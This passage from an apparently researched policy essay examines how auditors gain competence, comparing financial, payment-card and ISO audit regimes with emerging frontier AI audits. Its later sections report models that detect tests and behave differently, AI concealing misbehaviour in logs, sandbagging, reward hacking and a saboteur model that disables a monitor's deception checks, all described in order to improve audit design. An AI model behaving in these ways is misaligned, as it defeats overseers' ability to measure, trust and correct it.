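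Suppose Harbour Cold Store uses software that predicts when a refrigerator will fail. The certifier would check that someone is responsible for the software, that Harbour has considered what happens when a prediction is wrong, and that staff follow up errors. Harbour could pass even if the software missed half of all failures, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy.

The rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025, 19 months after the standard. They add to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers (ISO, 2025). They include competence criteria for certifiers' staff, which BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links to the certification market being new. Information security certifiers waited about as long for their own rules, but unlike AI certifiers, they had already practised on an earlier British standard.

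In September 2025 the British accreditation body UKAS was still developing its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, so some early certificates may have come from certifiers whose knowledge of AI no accreditation body had examined. Nobody appears to have published a duplicate-audit study or a seeded-fault test of these certifiers.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does the check itself, so it is not assurance. New York's law is stricter in requiring an outside auditor for hiring software.

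Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities designate and supervise. They mainly assess AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, along with some biometric systems.

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them to 2 December 2027 so that the necessary standards would be ready, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that missing technical standards helped cause the delay. The amended law also requires the European Commission to request unified standards, so that a manufacturer can follow one set for both the AI Act and the law governing its product.

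The standards could still be late. The Commission proposed that the obligations start only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with a limit of six or 12 months from that decision. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies now know when they must comply, but assessors may have to begin before anyone has settled the details of what compliance requires. Auditors of internal controls faced a similar problem in 2004, when the SEC approved their standard only five months before the first year-ends.

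There is little good information on whether the notified bodies are ready. AI CERTs, a training company, reported in May 2026 that many national authorities had not yet designated any, but gave no count. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's original proposal would give bodies that already assess products under other laws until 2 February 2028 to apply for designation. If the final law kept that date, some could apply just six months before manufacturers need them. Demand for assessments may build slowly, because a system already on the market needs one only if its design changes significantly after the manufacturers' deadline.

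### The UK roadmap

The UK has no general law that requires AI audits. Firms already sell AI assurance there, but clients have little basis for judging its quality, according to ICAEW (2025). In September 2025, the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) responded with its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The roadmap outlines three possible models for assuring quality and includes plans for a skills framework, better information sharing and a fund for new assurance methods.

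By June 2026 the government had begun to assemble a consortium. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on making AI assurance a profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) work on innovation and measurement. techUK, which represents technology companies, leads the industry advisory group. It says that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for evidence of assurance. Customers of this kind also drove demand for ISO certificates, which some organisations met by adopting the standards on paper only.

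The measurement work may matter most for auditors' learning. A professional qualification can show that an auditor has studied the subject, but auditors need a reliable measure of an AI system's behaviour to find out whether their judgements were right.

### The Illinois audit duty

California and New York both require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an independent audit of compliance (Cooley, 2026). New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiations (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to adopt an audit requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

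The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. By that date, it must have a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether safeguards are adequate, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents.

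The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't limit how many years it may keep the same auditor.

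The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods, list the staff who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the redactions are light, outsiders would learn more about the auditor's methods than they have from most DSA audit reports.

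The audit provisions create no body to license auditors or inspect their work. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general receive the redacted report, but these provisions do not require them to re-examine the evidence behind it. The Act also does not specify how an auditor demonstrates competence in audits that nobody has performed before. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

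### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

The most detailed proposal for such audits comes from Brundage and colleagues, a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). They want auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare developers' practices with company policies, regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

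One proposal is for auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a test of the public product would not reveal how staff use the internal one.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Unlike limited and reasonable assurance, they depend largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust:

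| Level | What it involves | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly concerns particular systems | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
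| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says that it monitors every internal use of its newest model. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the model and accept the company's description of the monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor might interview the monitoring staff and read their records. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to be able to detect whether the company had forged those records.

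Such a label would prevent some misunderstandings, since a reader who sees AAL-1 knows that the auditor relied on the company. But it doesn't measure the auditor's competence. Two auditors could have the same access at AAL-2, and one could miss a serious defect that the other found.

The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to check the auditors' work. Several of its contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI or could sell such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, but have some stake in a larger market for auditing.

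### What outside reviewers have seen

Developers have begun to give outsiders access to confidential material, but according to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products. When developers offer more access, they usually set the terms in individual contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has published several of the most thorough reviews. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other material, then sent a revised version in early March, which METR also reviewed. METR published both reviews with an appendix on the process and the differences between them. Company accounts also change during an audit, but outsiders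 rarely see what the auditor thought of the earlier draft.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report that covers the danger of AI automating research and development. It again published an original and an updated review. In both cases, Anthropic made the argument and METR judged it. A reviewer in this position can find errors in the argument but may be less likely to notice a risk the developer never raised.

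METR did more of the investigation itself in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that models produce before answering. METR also stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not made it withhold information important to its conclusions. Readers of a redacted report need such a statement because they can't judge for themselves what is missing.

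These reviews show that developers can share sensitive material with outsiders without an obvious disaster. They don't show how accurate the reviewers were, because no second team examined the same evidence. Participation was also voluntary, and companies with something to hide would have been less likely to take part.

### Why AI auditors may learn slowly

Auditors of internal controls improved somewhat in their second year, when many returned to the same clients and found much the same systems. AI auditors, however, will often find a different model when they return. For example, METR's reviews that dealt with Opus 4.6 came out in March and May 2026, and by November Anthropic had released several newer models, including Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

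An auditor who learns in August that a March test missed something can correct the test, but a model released since then may fail in other ways. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings may become misleading within days or weeks. Governance and safety culture change more slowly, so auditors can probably gain experience with them faster than with any one model.

The criteria are unsettled as well. Under the Illinois Act, developers write a framework that defines their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes their own safeguards, and the auditor checks whether they comply with the framework and the Act. This is as if Harbour chose its own temperature for storing vaccines and the auditor checked that it kept to that temperature. Two auditors might agree that two developers had followed their frameworks, even if one framework tolerated far more risk.

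There are also few frontier developers to practise on. Suppose eight companies qualify for the Illinois audit and each has a 10% chance of a serious defect in any given year. The chance that none of them has one is:

0.90^8 ≈ 0.43

Auditors would then have no serious defect to find at any of the eight clients in more than four years out of ten. There would be about four serious defects over five years, and an audit firm with two of the clients could expect to encounter only one. Auditors of internal controls, by contrast, found material weaknesses at hundreds of companies in each of their first two years.

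Accidents will provide little feedback either, because the Illinois Act mainly addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A developer with poor safeguards could go for years without causing one, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that its auditor was right. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, some of them less severe than a catastrophe, generally within 72 hours. But these reports are exempt from public disclosure, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, the first by January 2029, so an auditor will rarely learn which audit preceded an incident at another audit firm's client.

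Restricted access can make this worse. The Illinois Act requires developers to show auditors everything reasonably necessary, but lets developers restrict notes and copies and require auditors to read the material on the premises. These precautions are sensible because a developer's secrets could help a criminal or a hostile government. But PCAOB inspectors check audits using the auditor's papers. If an AI auditor can't keep the evidence, an inspector will struggle to check the conclusion later, and the firm can't use the case to train new staff.

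### Models that recognise tests

Harbour's staff may behave better on the day of an audit, but its refrigerators run as usual. An AI model, however, can sometimes detect that it is being tested and act differently, so the auditor may record good behaviour that would not occur in normal use.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses this problem in Anthropic's own automated audits. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or by how much.

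A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that recognising a test suppressed all misbehaviour in those 43% of transcripts, and that the situations were otherwise similar to the rest. Auditors would then see misbehaviour only in the other 57%:

true rate = observed rate / 0.57 ≈ 1.75 × observed rate

An observed rate of 1% would imply a true rate of about 1.8%. That correction would be manageable, but it rests on generous assumptions. The situations that most resemble tests may also be the most dangerous, and the tools may miss some cases where a model recognises a test. A model might even behave worse when it recognises a test, for instance because its actions seem to have no real consequences.

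Outside auditors cannot count on this becoming easier. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-deployment tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had already argued from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers acted. An auditor's experience could therefore lose value even if the standard and the client stayed the same.

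### Copies, repeated tests and logs

Auditors of AI also have some advantages that financial auditors lack. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so two auditors can test identical copies under identical conditions. If their findings differ, the difference can't be due to what they tested.

AI auditors can also repeat a test many times with little effort. An accountant who checks 25 invoices and finds no failures can conclude with 90% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9%. An AI auditor who runs a test 2,500 times without a failure can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Auditors could also vary the wording of a test and learn within hours whether the change affected the result, whereas the courts took years to consider the CardSystems audit.

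The lower limit holds only if the test resembles real use. If the model detects that all 2,500 runs are tests, the auditor has a precise estimate of its behaviour in tests, which may differ from its behaviour in real use.

Another advantage is that an AI system's operator can log every action it takes, and software can search logs that would take people years to read. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI used an AI model to review the full sequence of another model's reasoning and actions and label attempts to cheat. An auditor could use the same approach to examine all the logs instead of a sample, though someone would still have to check how often the reviewing model was wrong.

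Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says that recent incidents of AI misbehaviour were much easier to notice because they left a good deal of evidence in logs and other records. Rein adds that this helps only if the AI system can't interfere with the records, and argues that developers should protect their logging systems as carefully as any other critical part of their security. An auditor who relies on logs will therefore have to audit the logging system first.

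These advantages apply mostly to models. Auditors can't copy a safety committee or rerun the meeting at which executives decided to release a model. If auditors examine whole companies, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, they may quickly learn to test models but remain slow to learn how to judge decisions.

### Whether financial auditing is a good model

Financial auditors have long examined confidential records and published conclusions that outsiders can use. Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI needs something similar, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep some safety details secret and outsiders can't trust companies to check their own work. Several features of the Illinois Act come from financial auditing, including independence rules, an assessment of internal controls and a signed report.

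Auditing an AI developer resembles auditing a company's internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley. Like a material weakness, an inadequate safeguard at an AI developer can exist before it causes any harm. Many methods for testing a company's controls would also work at an AI developer. For example, an auditor checking whether a safety team can block a release in practice could ask for cases in which it did so and read the records.

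NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that there are no recognised standards or certified auditors, according to the website AnIntent. Control auditors also started with a new standard, but they belonged to an established profession, were trained in auditing and had clients whose accounts followed common rules. AI auditors also have to judge a risk that experts do not yet know how to measure.

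Financial auditors can also learn from restatements. AI auditors will have fewer visible errors to learn from, and some of the errors they miss could cause irreversible harm.

NetChoice's objection is a good reason to distrust early audit opinions, but a weaker reason to delay the audits, since a profession is unlikely to develop without clients. Financial auditing seems a sound guide for access, independence and supervision, but it is less useful for testing a model's behaviour. Product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own computer systems, are closer comparisons for that testing. A frontier audit will probably need both kinds of work, and few firms have experience of both.

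## What the cases share, where they differ and how long competence took

The table compares the four older regimes with the two laws that already require outside audits of algorithms. Certificates for AI management and audits of frontier developers are too new to have a record. A dash means nobody appears to have published evidence.

| Regime | Start | First public evidence of poor audits | First serious check on auditors | First evidence of improvement | Strength of that evidence |
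|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley control audits | November 2004 | 2005 | Inspections from 2005, stricter from 2010 | Efficiency: 2006. Finding real weaknesses: 2010 to 2013 | Efficiency: moderate. Finding weaknesses: fairly strong |
| PCI DSS | December 2004 | October 2007 | November 2008 | – | – |
| ISO 27001 | October 2005 | – | Accreditation from the start, with its own international rules from 2007 | – | – |
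| GDPR certification | October 2022 (the law applied from May 2018) | – | Accreditation from October 2022 | – | – |
| New York bias audits | July 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| Digital Services Act audits | Late 2024 | 2025 | – | Late 2025 (clearer reports) | Weak |

A blank doesn't mean the audits were good. In New York, for example, the evidence of poor compliance concerns employers and the city, not the auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley has the fullest row partly because companies must correct wrong accounts in public, so researchers could compare the auditors' opinions with the corrections.

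### How long auditors took to improve

Criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley audits came quickly. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) addressed problems in the first audits six months after the first year-ends. Payment card assessors had worked under the common standard for almost three years before eWEEK reported complaints about them, and for almost four before the Council began its quality programme.

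Auditors of internal controls became more efficient within a year or two, which is what the PCAOB's inspectors were mainly looking for at the time. They did not become visibly better at finding weaknesses. Among Big Four clients whose accounts later proved wrong, adverse opinions on controls became rarer until 2010, when inspectors began asking for more evidence, about six years after the first audits. Adverse opinions then became more common, but in 2013 they were still rarer than in 2005. The available evidence therefore does not establish any date by which these auditors were competent.

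The decline also occurred outside the largest firms. DeFond and Lennox found that adverse opinions fell from 10.8% to 2.3% of all control opinions at the other firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, and from 14.8% to 8.2% at the small firms it inspects every three years. Both groups also gave fewer adverse opinions to companies whose accounts were wrong. Because the pattern appeared in all three groups, a mistake in one firm's manual can't explain it.

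In another favourable sign, the PCAOB reported that US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients had a lower rate of serious deficiencies in its 2007 to 2010 inspections than in those from 2004 to 2006. But this result covers audits in general, not just audits of controls, which many of these firms' clients did not need.

For payment cards, the test with planted faults measured the scanning services only once, almost 15 years after the standard appeared, so nobody knows how they would have done in 2005.

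All these timings come from regimes that survived. Abandoned regimes might have had worse auditors, or strict ones that auditees refused to pay for, so it is unclear how leaving these regimes out affects the comparison. The regimes also can't be ranked against each other, because a deficiency rate, a count of planted faults and a retailer's complaint describe different things.

None of the four older regimes has a proper comparison group either. Even DeFond and Lennox had no uninspected US firms for comparison. The second Sarbanes-Oxley audits went better, but deadlines, experience, manuals and training had all improved at once. Experience may have contributed much less than the dates suggest.

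### Why auditors reached different conclusions

No single explanation for inconsistency fits every case. Vague criteria are the most convincing explanation for the WhatsApp dispute, where independent specialists disagreed about whether the same privacy notice was clear. Sarbanes-Oxley auditors also had trouble with the wording of their standard, AS2. Six days after the SEC approved it, the PCAOB's staff published 26 questions and answers on how to interpret it, and they had added three more sets by late January 2005.

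The payment card test shows that precise criteria are not enough. The scanning rules require a shop to fix any fault that scores at least 4 on a ten-point severity scale, and certain other faults whatever their score. But the services that Rahaman and colleagues tested differed widely in how many detected faults they let pass: none for Scanner 2, three for Scanner 5, four for Scanner 3, and seven each for Scanners 1, 4 and 6. The rules made only three of the 29 detectable faults optional to fix. Vendors have some discretion over severity scores, but a database that is open to the internet is an automatic failure.

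Inexperience seems to be the best explanation for the mistakes in the first Sarbanes-Oxley audits, because they are the kind one would expect from beginners in a hurry. Auditors were supposed to follow one transaction from start to finish, but a significant number of teams used several. Many of these teams switched to a new transaction at the points where errors were most likely, and some then failed to look closely at those points. Many auditors also asked the company's staff too few probing questions.

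But inexperience can't explain why the auditors' record on companies with wrong accounts got worse over five more years of practice. (Individual auditors may have stayed inexperienced, since firms keep hiring beginners.) Inexperience also fits the payment card test badly, because the scans ran without staff. Automation made the results identical for the two services that shared a scanning system, but results still differed between systems.

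Incentives explain missed defects better than they explain disagreement among auditors. If all auditors were equally eager to please their clients, they would overlook the same defects and agree, as the environmental auditors in Gujarat may have done. Incentives produce inconsistency when only some auditors resist them, and payment cards are the clearest case. One scanning vendor sent customers who disputed its findings to a more lenient competitor, and its founder told eWEEK that he had seen no penalties for vendors that found too little.

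The PCI Security Standards Council's rules did little to counter this pressure. According to American Banker's *Conflict-of-Interest Debate Brewing Over PCI Standard*, no formal policy stopped assessors from also helping shops to fix their systems, so an assessor could certify its own work. When the Council introduced its quality programme in 2008, the first of eight principles was to "uphold the best interest of the assessor client", although the bank is the party that relies on the assessment.

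But price competition alone doesn't explain the lenient scans. The most expensive service in the test certified the shop with 18 faults left, while one that cost a twelfth as much left 15. Not all clients want leniency, either, since security staff at some companies asked the vendor quoted by eWEEK to help persuade their managers to fix faults. Incentives of this kind also can't explain the WhatsApp dispute or the gap between the city's and the state's findings in New York, because the companies being examined didn't pay any of the officials involved.

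### Why forms replaced judgement

Checklist drift also has several possible causes. One is fear of blame, since an auditor who has completed every step on a form has something to show a court or an inspector. Some Sarbanes-Oxley auditors behaved as if they feared blame. The PCAOB observed that in the second year many auditors repeated a fixed percentage of the tests done by a company's own staff, for every significant account where they used that work. In the first year, some had done all the testing themselves, although the standard allowed them to use other people's work. But they may have thought that doing so was the best way to do a good audit that year and save work later, and some were worried about missing deadlines.

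Payment card assessors relied on forms even though they faced much weaker legal pressure. According to the consultant Rich Mogull, the card scheme pushed all liability for card security onto retailers and payment processors. The lawsuit over CardSystems shows that assessors faced some legal risk, but auditors can probably come to rely on forms even without the threat of liability.

A shortage of skilled staff is a better explanation for the first Sarbanes-Oxley audits. PCAOB inspectors thought senior auditors should have had more say in important decisions, such as which accounts and controls to test, and relied less on their firms' standard tools. South African certification managers likewise suspected that some ISO 9001 auditors used checklists to hide their incompetence. But in 2005, when deadlines had eased and the Sarbanes-Oxley auditors had more experience, they still chose accounts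 by size alone. A shortage of skilled staff may lead auditors to rely too much on standard tools, and they can then keep doing so after the shortage eases because the tools are still in place.

Automation made this easier, because many firms' tools picked the accounts. The same thing can happen when the auditee supplies the list of what to test, and in the second year a few auditors simply tested every control that the company had tested. Drift can also happen without software. The nine accounting firms' framework for grading deficiencies consisted of flowcharts with notes, and the ISO 9001 checklists repeated the text of the standard.

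Inspection can cause drift if auditors try to satisfy the inspector rather than inform the reader. One principle of the PCI Council's quality programme was that assessors' opinions should be "factual, documented and defendable", which may have led some assessors to concentrate on the paperwork. Inspectors of Sarbanes-Oxley audits may have encouraged a similar focus. DeFond and Lennox found that inspectors reported inadequate testing of controls in 17% of the audits they inspected, but in only 2% did they report poor evaluation of the weaknesses found. The second figure may be low because auditors judged severity well. However, inspectors can also show from a file that a test is missing more easily than that a judgement is wrong, which gives auditors a reason to add tests.

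*The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study that the PCAOB has published on its website, suggests that audit teams can often predict which of their audits their own firm will inspect, and put extra effort into them. Teams return to their earlier level of effort after a good rating, but after a bad one they work harder on the same client in later years. The client's financial reporting then improves if the firm's inspection programme is sound.

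Inspection therefore seems able to produce both better audits and work done for show. It can't have caused the drift in the first Sarbanes-Oxley audits, because most teams had finished them before inspectors looked at any. The stricter inspections after 2010 led to more adverse opinions for companies that probably deserved them, which is hard to explain if auditors were only improving their paperwork.

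### When consistency and judgement conflict

Suppose ten vaccine warehouses each have a serious defect. Six have a broken alarm, and four have a thermometer in the wrong place. If auditors use a form that covers only alarms, they will all find the same six defects. If they use their own judgement, each might find a different five of the ten.

The form gives a better result for a single audit, and auditors who use it agree perfectly. But a second auditor with the same form will find nothing new, and no number of such audits will reveal the badly placed thermometers. A second auditor using independent judgement would find, on average, half of the five defects the first missed, bringing the total to 7.5. A regime that removes all disagreement between its auditors may therefore also remove the best sign that its form is missing something.

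This doesn't mean that judgement is usually better. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same approach more consistently.

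A formula for grading control deficiencies might have helped inexperienced auditors in the same way. This makes the PCAOB's complaint about simplistic thresholds somewhat less persuasive, and the board accepted that standard tools were necessary for consistency. But Kahneman and Klein agree that a formula needs the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. In the experiment, the researcher knew the patients' actual diagnoses. In 2004 nobody had a set of deficiencies with known correct grades, so the nine firms could make auditors' grades more consistent but couldn't check whether they were right.

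Kahneman and Klein warn that people also tend to become less vigilant when they rely on a formula. An auditor who might have noticed the thermometer beside the cooling fan could stop looking for such things once the form has no space to record them.

### How rarely an auditor learns of a mistake

Experience teaches an auditor to find defects only if the auditor discovers which ones got away. Suppose an auditor does ten audits a year and one auditee in ten has a serious defect. The auditor misses two thirds of these defects, which is roughly what Rice and Weber found for companies that restated their accounts. Suppose also that one missed defect in five ever comes to light. This last figure is a guess, since nobody can count the defects that stay hidden. Then:

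corrections per year = 10 × 1/10 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 0.133

That averages about one correction every seven and a half years. The auditor has about a 67% chance of getting no correction in the first three years.

The auditor will do 75 audits in seven and a half years, and on average will report 2.5 serious defects and miss five. If the auditor never reports a defect that isn't there, about 72 of the 75 auditees get a clean opinion, and the auditor learns of only one clean opinion that was wrong. The auditor therefore seems to be right almost 99% of the time, despite missing two thirds of all serious defects.

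An auditor of frontier AI developers with only two clients a year would wait even longer for a correction, more than 37 years if the other figures stayed the same. Corrections also become rarer as an auditor improves. If the first auditor halved their miss rate, the wait would double to 15 years.

Kahneman and Klein's conclusions suggest that this is a poor way to become an expert. They argue that people develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings offer valid cues and they get long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions. Some learn to recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, and the test can then show whether they were right. Researchers had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, but Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus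 that expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

Auditors meet these conditions for some tasks but not others. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed auditors both among professions whose experts perform well and among those whose experts perform poorly. Auditors may be skilled with "hard" data, such as the money customers owe a company, but much less skilled at recognising signs of fraud.

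This may also explain why Sarbanes-Oxley auditors became efficient before they became better at finding weaknesses. An audit team learns within weeks whether it has exceeded its budget or missed a deadline, but it may never learn that it missed a weakness. In 2005 and 2006, inspectors also told firms where they were wasting effort.

Some feedback is worse than none because it misleads. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease and confirmed his own predictions. An auditor whose satisfied client returns every year is misled more mildly, because the client may be satisfied with an auditor who misses things. The PCI Council can mislead its assessors too. According to Dark Reading, when it revoked an assessment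 firm's approval in 2011, it advised the firm's customers to have another assessor review them, but let those who had already passed keep their status. Nobody could therefore tell from the revocation alone which of the passes had been wrong.

Kahneman and Klein's argument applies only partly to audits, because they were writing about intuition. Auditors work in teams, follow written procedures and have time to reconsider, so they can learn from a manual or a colleague's mistake as well as from their own mistakes. They also learn from the defects they find, though mostly about the kinds they already know how to recognise.

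A large firm also sees many more mistakes than any one auditor does. If 100 auditors each get a correction every seven and a half years, their firm gets about 13 a year. Many Big Four clients restated their accounts, about half within six months of the misstatement, yet the firms' record on such companies got worse until 2010. The firms had the information they needed to learn from their mistakes, but it seems to have had little effect on their audits until inspectors pressed them.

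## Ways to shorten the learning period for AI auditors

An auditor who learns of a missed defect only once in several years won't improve much just by doing more audits. An oversight body can change who chooses and pays auditors, give them faster feedback, and limit them at first to work they can do reliably. A large randomised experiment supports the first measure. The evidence for the other two is weaker, and some of it comes from other industries.

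### Planted faults and proficiency tests

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can make the same error for years without noticing. To catch such errors, proficiency testing providers send identical samples to many laboratories and compare the results. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Proficiency testing* reproduces an international definition of the method, which uses comparisons between laboratories to judge participants against criteria set in advance. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the providers. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the tests can supply evidence of competence, reveal an emerging problem and educate the laboratories. These are aims, and they don't show how quickly laboratories improve.

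For AI auditors, the sample could be a model with a planted fault, much as BuggyCart was an online shop with planted faults. AI researchers call such an exercise an auditing game. One team trains a model to misbehave in a hidden way, and another team tries to find out how. Human auditors have had mixed results:

| Exercise | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Find one model's hidden objective | Three of four teams succeeded |
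| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Identify which of five models underperform on purpose | One model right at first, two later |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Tell three saboteurs from two harmless models | All five right |

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of the first game. The model in that game had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it did so.

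The British game concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes how one team trained some models to underperform and others as decoys, and added distractions such as a habit of using double negatives. The other team tried ten detection methods. Jordan and Joseph give the scores in *Auditing games for sandbagging*. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average, but the team also had to say which tests each model was failing on purpose. Reading the models' answers didn't help, because the sandbaggers imitated weaker models very closely. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example restored its full performance every time, but the same training also improved the harmless models, so the improvement didn't show which models had been sandbagging.

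The third game was easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. When one of them had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it disabled the monitor's checks for deception. A researcher who normally performs Anthropic's own audits, helped by an automated tool, correctly classified all five models in the game within two hours. Guessing would achieve that one time in 32.

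An auditor's score therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the faults were to find. The samples were also tiny, and nobody retested the same people to see whether they had improved. The games are better evidence that planted faults can measure competence than that they can teach it.

The argument for training auditors with planted faults is the amount of feedback they provide. Under the assumptions of the earlier feedback calculation, an auditor with two clients a year waits more than 37 years for a correction. If the same auditor also looks for 12 planted faults a year and misses two thirds of them, they receive eight more corrections a year.

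The main cost is building the test systems and checking that they work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, a public collection of models with planted behaviours. Only seven passed, which required showing the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. An examiner who skipped this check could fail an auditor for missing a fault that the model barely showed.

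Public test models are useful for practice. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a replica of the kind of model used in Anthropic's first auditing game. But anyone can look up what is wrong with a public model, so examining auditors requires a steady supply of models whose faults are secret.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues accept that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model to have one narrow fault may leave traces. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would find real faults, but a bad score is a serious warning. Examiners can also recreate faults from real incidents. For audits of whole companies, they could create mock records that show, for example, managers releasing a model before the safety team had finished its review.

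### Duplicate audits and pay from a common pool

Better detection doesn't help if the auditor finds a defect and keeps quiet. The Gujarat experiment tested a remedy for this.

Gujarat had required environmental audits since 1996. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a full audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

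Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, the old system continued. In the other, they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
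- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The auditors' reports became much more honest:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
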